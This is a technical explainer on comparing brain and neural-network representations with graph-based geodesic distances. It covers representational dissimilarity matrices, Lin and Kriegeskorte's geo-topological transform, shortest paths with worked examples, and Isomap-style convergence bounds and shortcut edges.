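# Geodesic distances on graphs of neural response patterns as a way to compare brain and network representations

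## Comparing representations by the distances between response patterns

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often ask whether two systems represent the same things in the same way. The systems may be human and monkey visual cortex, two artificial neural networks that differ only in their training, or a network and the brain area it is meant to explain. A common approach is to present the same stimuli to both systems, measure the distance between each pair of responses within each system, and compare the two sets of distances. Most studies measure these distances in a straight line. If the responses lie on a curved surface, however, a straight line between two of them may pass through regions where no responses occur. A newer group of methods measures distance along the surface by connecting each response to its near neighbours and adding up the steps.

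### Response patterns and the table of distances

When an animal sees a photograph, each neuron in a visual area fires at some rate. The list of these rates is the response pattern to the photograph. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), each entry is the response of a voxel, a small block of tissue that pools the activity of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. In an artificial network, each entry is the activation of one unit in a layer. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat the pattern as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A hundred neurons make a space of a hundred dimensions, but distances in it follow the same formula as distances on paper.

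The response spaces of two brains or networks do not share axes, because there is no given correspondence between the neurons of two brains, the voxels of two people, or the units of two networks trained from different random weights. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which introduced the method of that name, starts from the difficulty of matching a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) point out in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that rotating a cloud of response patterns about the origin can give every neuron a new tuning (its profile of responses across the stimuli) while leaving every distance within the cloud unchanged. Two populations can therefore have identical distances among their patterns even if no neuron in one responds like any neuron in the other. One can fit a mapping from one population to the other, but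 this can be hard and generally requires a separate set of data.

The way round the problem is to compare distances. For two patterns $a$ and $b$ across $n$ neurons, the direct (Euclidean) distance is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

The researcher computes this distance for every pair of stimuli and enters the results in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). In the basic form described in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the table is square and symmetric, with the stimuli in the same order along both sides and zeros on the diagonal, where each stimulus is compared with itself. An experiment with 62 images yields 1,891 distances, one for each pair of different images. The rows and columns stand for stimuli rather than neurons, and the stimuli are the same for both systems.

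Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by comparing their representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) for the same stimuli. It usually correlates the corresponding entries, often by rank, because there is seldom reason to expect distances in an fMRI scan to be proportional to distances in a model. A high correlation means that stimulus pairs that are far apart in one system tend to be far apart in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score in machine learning, makes a similar comparison using tables of pairwise similarities instead of distances.

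If the noise in the responses is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction and independent of the stimulus, the greater the direct distance between two patterns, the more accurately an ideal observer could tell the two stimuli apart. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, researchers can first rescale the space by the noise covariance, which gives the Mahalanobis distance. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that under these conditions the geometry determines how well a decoder can recover any distinction among the stimuli. It does not reveal whether a few selective neurons carry that distinction or many carry it jointly.

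### Flat sheets and rolled ones

Experiments use a finite set of stimuli, but many stimuli vary continuously. If each neuron's firing varies continuously with the orientation of a set of stripes, the response pattern traces a closed curve through the response space as the stripes turn through all their orientations. The representation manifold is the continuous set of response patterns that such a range of stimuli would evoke. In Kriegeskorte and Wei's smallest example, the responses of two neurons vary with orientation as sine waves. The manifold is a circle when the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart, and it flattens into an ellipse as the offset grows. If the stimuli vary in two properties, such as orientation and stripe width, the manifold is a sheet instead of a curve.

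A manifold is a set that resembles flat space, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, near each of its points. A figure eight is not a manifold, because four arms meet at its crossing. Some pairs of tuning curves produce such a crossing, and adding a third neuron can separate the strands and make the set a manifold again, so whether the response patterns form a manifold may depend on which neurons the experimenter recorded. Noise complicates the question further by scattering the patterns off the curve or surface they would otherwise form. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose comparing brains and networks by distances along the manifold, and they call it an "empirical question" whether a given population's responses form a manifold at all.

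Some representations do not appear to lie on a smooth manifold. The tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) rejected smooth manifold structure for token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for word fragments at the input of a language model. This result implies that the set is irregular somewhere, but it does not identify the kind of irregularity. One can still build a graph on an irregular set and find shortest paths through it, but those paths may not estimate distances along a smooth surface.

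When response patterns lie on a surface, the straight-line distance between two of them can be much shorter than the distance along the surface. If a sheet of paper with two dots ten centimetres apart is rolled into a loose scroll, with a one-centimetre gap between turns, one dot can end up directly over the other. The straight line between the dots then crosses the gap and measures one centimetre, but the shortest path along the paper is still ten centimetres because rolling does not stretch the sheet. Similarly, the manifold distance between two response patterns is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the representation manifold.

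A sheet's intrinsic geometry consists of the distances and angles within it, and its extrinsic geometry is its shape and position in the surrounding space. In *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) argue that comparisons between networks should be based on intrinsic geometry, using the example of a plane and a rolled plane. All distances and angles along the two surfaces are the same, but CKA gives the pair a low similarity, and so does Procrustes analysis, which rotates one cloud of points onto the other and measures the misfit.

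Conversely, two curves can occupy almost the same place but differ greatly in length. A fine zigzag along a straight line is 1.41 times as long as the line if its teeth slope at 45 degrees, however small they are, and steeper teeth lengthen it without limit. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show that the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic similarity can be arbitrarily large. They prefer intrinsic similarity because, in their view, a network computes by stretching and warping the manifold of its inputs, and how the result is embedded in the hidden layer is less informative about that computation.

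A simulation by Kriegeskorte and Wei gives a good reason to keep the extrinsic geometry. They spaced 30 stimuli evenly along a line in the response space of two neurons, then bent the line into a curve and finally into a fold, keeping its length fixed. Neighbouring stimuli remained as easy to tell apart as before. But stimuli on opposite arms of the fold came close together, and noise made them harder to tell apart, so the responses carried less information about which stimulus had occurred. A later stage of the brain receives only the noisy response pattern, so its ability to distinguish two stimuli depends on the straight-line distance between their responses. Manifold distance instead measures how much the response must change in total if the stimulus changes gradually from one to the other.

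### What topology keeps

Topology discards more information than either geometry. It ignores lengths, angles and curvature, and keeps only the properties that survive stretching and bending a shape without tearing it or gluing parts together, such as the number of separate pieces, which parts are connected and which loops exist. A circle, an ellipse and a crescent-shaped loop are topologically the same, but a figure eight is different because it has two loops. The discarded information can matter. If a population encodes vertical and horizontal edges more precisely than slanted ones, its response patterns will still form a ring, as Lin and Kriegeskorte note, and the topology does not show the extra precision.

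*What can topology tell us about the neural code?* (Curto, 2016) discusses place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when a rat crosses one particular patch of its surroundings. One could in principle use a list of which cells fire together to tell a room with an obstacle in the middle from a room without one, even with no map of the patches. The same approach applied to grid cells, which fire at many points on a hexagonal lattice, gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

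Persistent homology is a method for finding such features in a finite set of points. It joins all pairs closer than some radius, increases the radius from zero, and records when each cluster, loop or enclosed void appears and disappears. Features that last over a wide range of radii probably belong to the underlying shape, while short-lived ones may be due to sampling or noise.

RSA can miss these features almost entirely. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) sampled 1,000 points from a torus, projected them onto a flat ring and found a rank correlation of 0.986 between the two RDMs. The torus has two independent loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube, so it could represent two cyclic variables, while the ring could represent only one. Flattening the tube evidently changes few distances by much, so it has little effect on a correlation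 over all pairs.

The choice of distance matters here too. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* analyses recordings of up to 50,000 neurons from mice that viewed rotated images. It recovers the expected ring with a suitable distance measure, but not with straight-line distance.

### Shortest paths through a graph

Graph distances retain more information than connectivity alone but less than the full geometry of an RDM. A graph is a set of nodes, here one per stimulus, with edges joining some pairs of nodes. Each edge has a weight, here a length derived from the distance between the two stimuli's response patterns. A path is a chain of edges, and its length is the sum of their weights. The graph distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest path between them, or infinity if there is none.

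How closely the graph distance matches the manifold distance depends on which pairs of patterns are joined by an edge. For example, if seven patterns are equally spaced around half a circle of radius 1, the direct distance between the two ends is 2 and the manifold distance is π, about 3.14. If edges join only successive patterns, each edge is about 0.52 long and the graph distance between the ends is about 3.11, close to the manifold distance. Adding an edge directly between the ends reduces the graph distance to 2. In real data, the match also depends on how densely the stimuli cover the manifold and how noisy the measurements are.

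### Why very small and very large distances count for less

Lin and Kriegeskorte adjust the measured distances before using them as edge weights in a graph. They set distances up to a lower threshold to zero and give no edge to pairs at or beyond an upper threshold. They then collect the lengths of the shortest paths through the graph in a representational geodesic-distance matrix (RGDM).

Measurement noise makes small distances unreliable. Two measurements of the same response pattern never agree exactly, so two stimuli with identical true patterns will still appear some distance apart. If each of $n$ channels adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each measurement, the squared distance is too large by $2n\sigma^2$ on average. This excess hardly matters for a pair that is far apart, but it may be most of the measured value for a close pair, so the order of the smallest entries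 in the RDM can be due to chance. Estimators that combine independent repetitions of the experiment remove the average excess, but not the scatter around it.

Once two patterns are so far apart that an observer never confuses them, moving them further apart does not make the representation more useful. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe a case in which the direct distance levels off on its own. If neurons are narrowly tuned, edges that differ by 30 degrees may excite separate sets of cells, which puts their patterns as far apart as those of edges that differ by 90 degrees. But if the neurons cover all orientations evenly, the distance along the ring of responses is still three times as large for a 90-degree difference as for a 30-degree one.

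Lin and Kriegeskorte also note that in a high-dimensional space, a flat boundary can usually separate randomly scattered clusters into any two groups, so the clusters' exact arrangement may matter little to later stages of processing. They compare the representation to a storage room where related things belong together, and where only one direction leads towards a given shelf but many lead away from it. They therefore hypothesize that variation among large distances is specific to the individual brain or network, and that compressing it would make the shared part of the representation easier to see.

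Networks that perform a task almost equally well can still have very different RDMs. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached an accuracy between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent. They then computed an RDM for 1,000 images at every layer of each copy. The RDMs were highly similar across copies in the first layer, but in the last layer those of two copies shared on average only 44 per cent of their variance.

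The differences between the network copies fit the hypothesis poorly, though, because most of them came from the arrangement of images within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the patterns of the 100 images in each category and compared only the ten averages, the shared variance rose to 88 per cent. Deeper layers increasingly cluster images by category, so distances between categories are generally larger than distances within them, and the copies shared the broad layout of the categories. The test is indirect, since averaging over 100 images hides how single images from different categories vary. Still, the result supports justifying the upper threshold by discriminability more than by differences between individuals.

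## How the matrix of graph distances is built

Lin and Kriegeskorte compute the graph distances from an ordinary RDM alone, so a researcher can run the calculation on a published table of distances without having the response patterns.

### Rescaling the direct distances

Let $d_{i,j}$ be the direct distance between the response patterns of stimuli $i$ and $j$. Given a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$, the rescaled distance is

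$$GT_{l,u}(d_{i,j})=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{d_{i,j}-l}{u-l}\right)\right).$$

GT is short for geo-topological. Applying the formula to every entry of the RDM gives the representational geo-topological matrix (RGTM). Distances up to $l$ become 0, distances of $u$ or more become 1, and a distance halfway between the two thresholds becomes 0.5. Lin and Kriegeskorte chose a straight line between the thresholds for simplicity and mention logistic and cosine curves as alternatives.

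If $l$ is 0 and $u$ is the largest distance in the RDM, the RGTM is just the RDM divided by a constant. As the thresholds approach each other, the RGTM becomes almost binary, with 0 for neighbours and 1 for all other pairs. Lin and Kriegeskorte require $l$ to be smaller than $u$. They note that equal thresholds are possible and would make every entry either 0 or 1, but would complicate the formula. The level of the thresholds also matters, because two low thresholds separate the closest neighbours from all other pairs, while two high ones separate the most distant pairs from the rest.

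### Joining nearby stimuli

An edge joins two stimuli only if their direct distance is below $u$, and its weight is the pair's entry in the RGTM. Pairs with an entry of 1 therefore have no edge. If they had an edge of weight 1, every pair would be directly connected and no graph distance could exceed 1. Without these edges, a path between distant stimuli has to pass through other stimuli, and its length can be well above 1.

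Suppose five stimuli evoke the response patterns A (0,0), B (1,0), C (2,0), D (2,1) and E (2,2) in a population of two neurons. The points form an L with its corner at C. With $l=0$ and $u=1.5$, the graph has five edges. Four connect successive points and have length 1, and the fifth cuts across the corner from B to D and has length 1.41. Since $l$ is 0, each edge's weight is its length divided by 1.5.

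| Pair | Direct distance | RGTM entry | Shortest path | Graph distance | Length of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E | 1.00 | 0.67 | direct edge | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B and D | 1.41 | 0.94 | direct edge | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| A and C | 2.00 | 1 | A-B-C | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| C and E | 2.00 | 1 | C-D-E | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| A and D | 2.24 | 1 | A-B-D | 1.61 | 2.41 |
| B and E | 2.24 | 1 | B-D-E | 1.61 | 2.41 |
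| A and E | 2.83 | 1 | A-B-D-E | 2.28 | 3.41 |

The last five pairs all have the same value in the RGTM, but most of them differ again in graph distance. From A to E, the direct distance is 2.83 and the path through every point has length 4. The shortest path in the graph skips C, so its length is 3.41.

The correct length depends on the shape of the representation manifold, which five points do not determine. If the full set of response patterns is an L-shaped curve, the manifold distance from A to E is 4 and the edge from B to D is a shortcut. If the patterns fill a square, the straight line from A to E stays inside the set, so 2.83 is correct. Lowering $u$ to 1.2 removes the edge from B to D and lengthens the path from A to E to 4. Raising $u$ to 2.5 adds edges from A to D and from B to E, which shortens the path to 3.24, and at $u=3$ a direct edge joins A to E. Theorems on when graph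 distances converge on manifold distances assume that the samples become dense, but the few dozen stimuli in a typical experiment are far from dense.

### Finding the shortest paths

Lin and Kriegeskorte find the shortest paths with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from one starting node. The only edge from A leads to B and has length 0.67, so the distance to B is final. Edges from B reach C at a total distance of 1.33 and D at 1.61. C is nearer, so its distance becomes final next. Reaching D through C would give a total of 2.00, which is longer than 1.61, so the algorithm keeps the direct route from B to D. The distance to D then becomes final, and the edge from D reaches E at 2.28.

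The algorithm can treat the distance to the nearest unfinished node as final because no edge has a negative weight, so any route through a more distant node would be at least as long. The transform guarantees non-negative weights by setting every direct distance up to $l$ to zero. This is needed because some estimators of direct distance subtract the average effect of noise and can return negative values for pairs with nearly identical patterns.

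One run gives all the distances from one stimulus, so a researcher repeats it with every stimulus as the starting point, which takes 62 runs for an experiment with 62 images. The results fill the RGDM, which has the same rows and columns as the RDM.

### Pairs with no path and pairs at zero distance

In the example, every pair has an infinite graph distance when $u$ is 1 or less, because the graph then has no edges. In a larger set, infinite distances appear when the patterns fall into clusters separated by gaps of at least $u$. An infinite entry shows that two stimuli belong to separate pieces of the graph, but it is awkward to compare. Subtracting a finite number from infinity gives infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity is undefined. An analyst can raise $u$ until the graph is connected, leave the pair out, or substitute a large finite number. Leaving the pair out discards the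 information that its stimuli are in separate pieces, and a substitute makes the result depend on an arbitrary number.

Two stimuli with a direct distance of at most $l$ are joined by an edge of length zero. Lin and Kriegeskorte keep them as separate nodes rather than merging them, so that the tables of different brains and models stay directly comparable. If B and C merged in one person's data but not in another's, the first table would have four rows and the second five, and the first would have no entry to compare with the second person's distance from B to C. Paths can still cross the zero-length edge without getting longer, and when $l$ is above zero, a chain of such edges can reduce the graph distance between even distant stimuli to zero.

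Zeros can also have a different meaning in software. In a four-node chain example from giotto-ai's documentation of its general library for topological data analysis, an off-diagonal zero in the input matrix means that two nodes have no edge. In an RGTM, a zero means an edge of length zero, and a 1 means no edge. A researcher must therefore convert an RGTM before passing it to a general shortest-path routine.

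### Why the other stimuli matter

If the experimenter had not shown stimulus B, the nearest pattern to A would be C, at a distance of 2. That is above $u$, so A would have no edges and its graph distance to E would be infinite. The response patterns to A and E would not change, and neither would the direct distance of 2.83 between them. Leaving out C would not affect the graph distance from A to E, because the shortest path does not pass through it. Adding a stimulus can also change the graph distance. With a sixth pattern at (1,1), a path of two equal steps would lead from A to E along the diagonal, with a length of 2.83.

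Lin and Kriegeskorte point out this dependence and contrast it with the Mahalanobis distance between two stimuli, which does not change with the other stimuli in the analysis. If two laboratories share half of their images, they can compare the direct distances between the shared images but not the graph distances in their finished RGDMs, because the paths may pass through images that only one laboratory used. To compare the graph distances fairly, they have to cut both RDMs down to the shared images before building the graphs.

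A similar problem arises when combining several partial experiments into one matrix. *Operations on RDMs*, a page in the documentation of rsatoolbox, an open-source Python library for RSA, describes a function that expands partial RDMs to a common set of stimuli and marks the missing pairs. This works for direct distances because each entry depends only on its own pair of stimuli. Graph distances computed separately from each partial RDM would leave out every path that crosses from one to another.

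The dependence also complicates statistical tests. RSA analysts often resample the stimuli with replacement to judge whether a result would hold for new stimuli. With 62 images, an average resample omits more than a third of them. If analysts rebuild the graph each time, some paths grow longer or vanish because there are fewer distinct stimuli. If they keep the original graph distances, the paths run through images that are not in the resample. Neither option reproduces the result of a new experiment with 62 different images.

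### Thresholds as shares of the pairs

In the example, $u=1.5$ is in the units of the neurons' responses. Distances in an fMRI scan and distances in a network layer may differ in size by any factor, so a threshold that joins every pair in one could join none in the other. Lin and Kriegeskorte therefore define $l$ and $u$ as quantiles of the distances in each RDM. If $u$ is the median, about half of the pairs lie below it in each system, whatever the units. For the five points, the median distance is 1.71, which keeps the same five edges as before. Without B, the median rises to 2, but the distance from A to C is also 2, so A still has no edge.

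Quantiles make representations easier to compare, but they don't account for noise, which affects how many small distances are unreliable. If $l$ is the tenth percentile, a tenth of the pairs get a distance of zero whether the recording is very clean or very noisy. In a network layer without noise, the transform would erase real differences.

Clustered patterns can require a higher threshold to form a connected graph. Suppose an experiment shows 31 faces and 31 places, and every distance within a category is smaller than every distance between the categories. Of the 1,891 pairs, 930 (about 49 per cent) are within a category. No edge joins a face to a place until $u$ exceeds the 49th percentile, and below that the graph distance is infinite for all 961 mixed pairs. By contrast, 62 patterns evenly spaced along a curve need only 61 edges to be connected, about 3 per cent of the pairs. The same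 quantile can therefore leave one system's graph disconnected and another's densely connected.

### Ranks instead of distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte replace the distances with their ranks before applying the transform. The smallest distance in an RDM becomes 1, the next smallest 2, and so on up to 1,891 for 62 images. rsatoolbox has a function for this, which by default gives tied distances the average of their ranks. Ranking keeps the order of the distances, so it does not change which pairs fall below a quantile threshold. It does change the edge weights, and therefore the graph distances, which are sums of edge weights.

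In the five-point example, the four distances of 1 tie for ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, while the distance from B to D gets 5. If the lower threshold is still zero, all weights are proportional to these ranks. The path A-B-D-E is 3.41 long and the path through every point is 4 long, but both have a rank sum of 10 (2.5 + 5 + 2.5 and 4 × 2.5). The edge from B to D would keep rank 5 at any length between 1 and 2, as long as the order of the distances did not change.

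A sum of ranks is therefore not a length in general, and how much it differs from one depends on the shape of the data. The rank of a distance is roughly the number of pairs that are closer together. If stimuli cover a curve evenly, doubling a small distance doubles the number of closer pairs, so ranks grow in proportion to distances and their sum behaves much like a length. On a two-dimensional sheet, doubling the distance quadruples the number of closer pairs. One step of length 2 then adds as much to the sum as four steps of length 1, although it goes only half as far. The path with the smallest sum thus tends to take many small steps and to run through regions where stimuli are crowded, even if that means a detour.

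Using ranks as edge weights may be acceptable for identifying which of several tables resembles another, because ranks put all systems on the same scale and prevent a stray large distance from dominating the result. It is a poor choice for estimating manifold distances, for which researchers should use the distances themselves as edge weights, with $l$ set to zero.

### Other ways to choose the edges

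Lin and Kriegeskorte mention some alternatives that they did not use for their own RGDMs. One is to give all edges the same weight, so that the graph distance is the number of steps. In the example, A and E are then three steps apart, and the edge from B to D counts the same as the edge from A to B, although B to D is 41 per cent longer. General graph software such as giotto-ai also supports this version, with a setting that minimizes the number of edges along a path and ignores their weights.

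Such a binary graph can connect the $k$ pairs with the smallest distances in the whole RDM. Apart from ties, this selects the same edges as an upper threshold set at a quantile, so it has the same problem with clusters. Alternatively, the graph can connect each stimulus to its own $k$ nearest neighbours, so that no stimulus is completely isolated. If the experimenter leaves out B and sets $k$ to 1, A still gets an edge to C and remains connected to E. The drawback is that this edge crosses a gap of 2, which may contain no response patterns.

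Nearness is also not always mutual. C is the nearest neighbour of A in the set without B, but D is nearer to C than A is. An analyst has to decide whether an edge requires both stimuli to be among each other's nearest neighbours or only one of them. Under the stricter rule, A again has no edges. Two distant clusters can also remain unconnected if each has more than $k$ members, because all the nearest neighbours of every stimulus may then lie within its own cluster.

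### Comparing two tables

Once two systems have RGDMs for the same stimuli, a researcher can compare corresponding entries as in ordinary RSA. Lin and Kriegeskorte use the Euclidean distance between RGDMs, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. To identify an unknown network layer, they average each layer's RGDM over the other trained copies of the network and choose the layer whose average is closest to the unknown layer's RGDM.

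If the L is straightened so that its five patterns lie in a row, one unit apart, and $u$ is still 1.5, the graph loses the edge from B to D. The RGTMs of the L and the row differ in a single entry, 0.94 against 1, so the Euclidean distance between them is 0.06. The RGDMs differ by 0.39 in each of four entries, because the shortest paths for four pairs in the L use that edge, and the Euclidean distance between them is 0.78. One edge can thus change many graph distances at once, which is useful if the edge reflects the manifold but harmful if it results from noise.

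The ranks have a convenient consequence for RGTMs. If two systems have no ties and use the same quantiles, their RGTMs contain exactly the same numbers in different places. With $N$ pairs, a variance $\sigma^2$ that both tables share, and a correlation $r$ between them, the squared Euclidean distance is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(x_k-y_k)^2=2N\sigma^2(1-r).$$

Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that the correlation, the cosine similarity and the Euclidean distance would all have selected the same models. This conclusion does not hold for RGDMs. Five edges can join five stimuli in a ring, where no two are more than two steps apart, or in the pattern of the L, where A and E are three steps apart. Even if the edge weights are identical, the path sums differ, so the Euclidean distance between two RGDMs also depends on overall path length.

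Rank correlations are another option, but an RGTM has many ties at 0 and 1. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) recommends $\rho_a$, the average Spearman correlation when ties are broken at random, because the standard Spearman correlation favours models that predict ties. It also advises transforming both RDMs in the same way before comparing them. This advice matters more for RGDMs than for RGTMs. The RGTM transform never reverses the order of two distances, whereas the shortest paths in an RGDM can make a pair with a small direct distance one of the most distant, as with points on different turns of a rolled sheet.

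The rsatoolbox guide lists functions for the geo-topological and geodesic transforms. A separate reference page in the documentation covers only ranking and the removal of negative values, so users need to check that their installed version has the geo-topological and geodesic functions.

### Choosing the thresholds without bias

A researcher who tries many pairs of thresholds on the same data and reports the best one will overstate the result. If ten independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. The chance is lower for tests with neighbouring thresholds, which are far from independent, but it stays above 5 per cent.

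A theory may directly predict which stimuli are neighbours, for example that gratings of all orientations form a ring, in which case no thresholds need to be chosen. Lin and Kriegeskorte recommend writing such a prediction as an RGTM and comparing it with the untransformed brain RDM using $\rho_a$. If a model predicts a full set of distances and the question is how well it captures the topology, thresholds are needed. Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest taking them from the density of connections that the theories imply, or from an earlier study with different data.

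Lin and Kriegeskorte propose that researchers who want to explore several settings pick a small number in advance, enter each resulting RGTM as a separate model, and correct for the number of comparisons. Researchers can also run an independent analysis to measure how accurately each setting identifies known brain regions or network layers. The settings that do this best may not give the best estimates of manifold distance, because an RGTM can distinguish regions or layers even if its entries are not accurate distances. Whatever procedure researchers use, Lin and Kriegeskorte ask them to report the whole search, including the settings they tried and dropped.

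## When shortest paths match distances along the manifold

Graph distance became a standard tool through Isomap, a dimension-reduction algorithm that Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford introduced in 2000. Dimension reduction represents points that have many coordinates using only a few, while preserving some of the relations among the points. Isomap joins nearby points with edges, finds the shortest path between every pair of points, and arranges the points in a flat space so that straight-line distances match the path lengths as closely as possible. Its best-known demonstration used 1,000 points on a Swiss roll, a sheet curled into a spiral.

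Computing an RGDM requires the edges and the shortest paths but not the flat arrangement. If $l$ is zero and the analyst has not replaced distances with ranks, each edge weight in Lin and Kriegeskorte's graph is the direct distance divided by $u$. The graph distances then equal Isomap's up to a constant factor, so the theorems about Isomap's graph apply to them.

### Too few edges and too many

The seven patterns are spaced 30 degrees apart on half a circle of radius 1, so the manifold distance between the two ends is 3.142. How closely the shortest path matches this distance depends heavily on the longest edge in the graph.

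| Longest edge allowed | Shortest path between the ends | Graph distance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.518 | none | infinite | |
| 0.518 | six edges of 30° | 3.106 | 1.1% |
| 1.000 | three edges of 60° | 3.000 | 4.5% |
| 1.414 | two edges of 90° | 2.828 | 10.0% |
| 1.732 | one edge of 120°, one of 60° | 2.732 | 13.0% |
| 1.932 | one edge of 150°, one of 30° | 2.449 | 22.0% |
| 2.000 | one edge of 180° | 2.000 | 36.3% |

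Every edge is a straight chord, so it is shorter than the arc it spans, and the difference grows with the length of the chord. If the limit on edge length is below 0.518, the graph has no edges. On a single curve measured without noise, the best limit is therefore the smallest one that keeps the graph connected.

A common way to repair a disconnected nearest-neighbour graph is to join its pieces using a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects every node. Vieth, Lelieveldt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Manifold-Preserving Superpixel Hierarchies and Embeddings for the Exploration of High-Dimensional Images*. The repair makes all distances finite, but the added edges may cross regions where the manifold has no patterns.

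On a surface, too few edges can also make the paths too long. Suppose the patterns form a square grid on a flat sheet and edges join only horizontal and vertical neighbours. The shortest path along edges between opposite corners of a unit square then has length 2 instead of 1.41. A finer grid does not help if the maximum edge length shrinks with the spacing, because a staircase with smaller steps is just as long. Adding the diagonals of the grid cells reduces the worst excess to about 8 per cent, and also adding edges to points a knight's move away reduces it to under 3 per cent. The longest edge should therefore be several times the spacing between patterns, but short compared with the surface's bends.

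### The two-sided bound

Bernstein, de Silva, Langford and Tenenbaum turned these requirements into a theorem in 2000. Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020), in *Rehabilitating Isomap*, give a simplified version with a full proof. It uses four quantities besides the tolerance $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1:

- $u$ is the longest edge allowed, and the graph contains every edge up to that length.
- $\delta$ measures the gaps in the sample. Every place on the manifold lies less than $\delta$ from some sampled pattern, measured along the manifold.
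- $r_0$ is the minimum radius of curvature, the radius of the tightest bend in any geodesic. A geodesic is a path that runs as straight as the manifold allows.
- $s_0$ is the minimum branch separation. Any two patterns with a direct distance below $s_0$ are at most $\pi r_0$ apart along the manifold.

If

$$\delta<\frac{\lambda u}{4},\qquad u<\frac{2}{\pi}\,r_0\sqrt{24\lambda},\qquad u<s_0,$$

then the graph distance $d_G$ and the manifold distance $d_M$ satisfy, for every pair of sampled patterns,

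$$(1-\lambda)\,d_M\le d_G\le(1+\lambda)\,d_M.$$

The original theorem is a little more flexible. As *Universally consistent estimation of the reach* (2021) restates it, the graph must contain all edges up to one length and none above a second, larger length. Edges in between are optional. The two sides of the bound can also have different tolerances.

Dense sampling limits how far the graph distance can exceed the manifold distance. Suppose markers lie at intervals of $u-2\delta$ along the shortest manifold path between two patterns, and each marker has a sampled pattern within $\delta$. The patterns chosen for successive markers are at most $\delta+(u-2\delta)+\delta=u$ apart, so the graph has an edge between them. The chain of these edges is at most $u/(u-2\delta)$ times the manifold distance, a factor below $1+\lambda$ when $\delta<\lambda u/4$. The shortest path in the graph is no longer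 than this chain.

Curvature and branch separation control the lower side, where the danger is that edges cut corners. For a given length and a given limit on curvature, the arc whose ends come closest together is part of a circle. An arc of length $\ell$, up to half the circumference of a circle of radius $r_0$, therefore has a chord of at least

$$2r_0\sin\!\left(\frac{\ell}{2r_0}\right)\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{\ell^2}{24r_0^2}\right)\ell.$$

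For arcs of 30 degrees on the unit circle, the right-hand side gives a shortfall of 1.1 per cent, as in the table. Doubling the arc to 60 degrees roughly quadruples the shortfall. The limit on $u$ keeps the shortfall below $\lambda$ for each edge, and the condition $u<s_0$ makes each edge's arc short enough for the inequality to apply.

The guarantee is very conservative. For the seven patterns on the half circle, the middle of each gap is 0.262 from the nearest pattern, and the conditions cannot hold for any tolerance below about 48 per cent. Even at that tolerance, $u$ must be about 2.17, which is more than the diameter of the circle, so every pair would have an edge and the graph distances would be the direct distances. Guaranteeing an error below 5 per cent takes 182 evenly spaced patterns, although joining immediate neighbours among the original seven already gives an error of 1.1 per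 cent. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since its constants must cover the worst arrangement of patterns on any manifold with the same bends.

### Edges across a fold

Cutting corners on a gentle bend shortens a distance by a few per cent, but an edge across a fold can remove most of the distance. In the rolled sheet of paper, two dots ten centimetres apart along the paper lay only one centimetre apart across the gap between turns. If $u$ is above one centimetre, a shortcut edge can join them directly. Shortcut edges can occur even in clean data, although noise creates more of them. They also affect other pairs, because paths that would have gone round the turn can now cross the gap.

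Keeping $u$ below the branch separation rules out such edges, but the sample must then be dense enough for short edges to suffice. With a tolerance of 10 per cent and $u$ just under one centimetre, $\delta$ must be below a quarter of a millimetre. Covering the sheet of paper that finely requires more than 600 evenly placed patterns per square centimetre.

*Universally consistent estimation of the reach* accounts for both bends and folds with a single number, the reach. The reach of a set is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a unique nearest point in the set. It cannot exceed the radius of the tightest bend or half the gap between two folds, so the rolled sheet has a reach of at most half a centimetre. With the reach in place of $r_0$, the chord inequality holds for every pair of points whose direct distance is at most twice the reach, even if the set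 is not smooth.

Balasubramanian and Schwartz criticised Isomap on this point soon after it appeared, calling its graph an "unreliable estimate of surface connectivity". A researcher with real data knows neither the branch separation nor the reach, so they cannot simply set $u$ below the safe limit.

Some recent methods detect shortcuts from the graph itself. In *EmbedOR* (2025), Saidi, Hickok and colleagues score each edge by its Ollivier-Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbours of the edge's two ends. The score is 1 if the ends share all their neighbours and falls to −2 if the two sets of neighbours are separate and unconnected. A shortcut tends to join neighbourhoods with little in common, so its score is usually low. The method lengthens low-scoring edges, so shortest paths tend to avoid them.

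Their theorem gives limited support for using the adjusted distance as a manifold distance. It shows that, for uniform random samples, the adjusted distance between two points in the same connected piece is, with high probability, between a seventh of their straight-line distance and their manifold distance. This range is very wide. The theorem is more useful for clustering, because a companion result shows that distances between separate pieces can be made large.

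The score also works only if the graph is reasonably dense. If edges join only immediate neighbours on the half circle and one shortcut joins the two ends, the graph is a ring of seven nodes. All seven edges then score −2, so the score does not distinguish the shortcut from the other edges. Here the shortcut could still be identified by its length, but not if the ends of the curve nearly touched.

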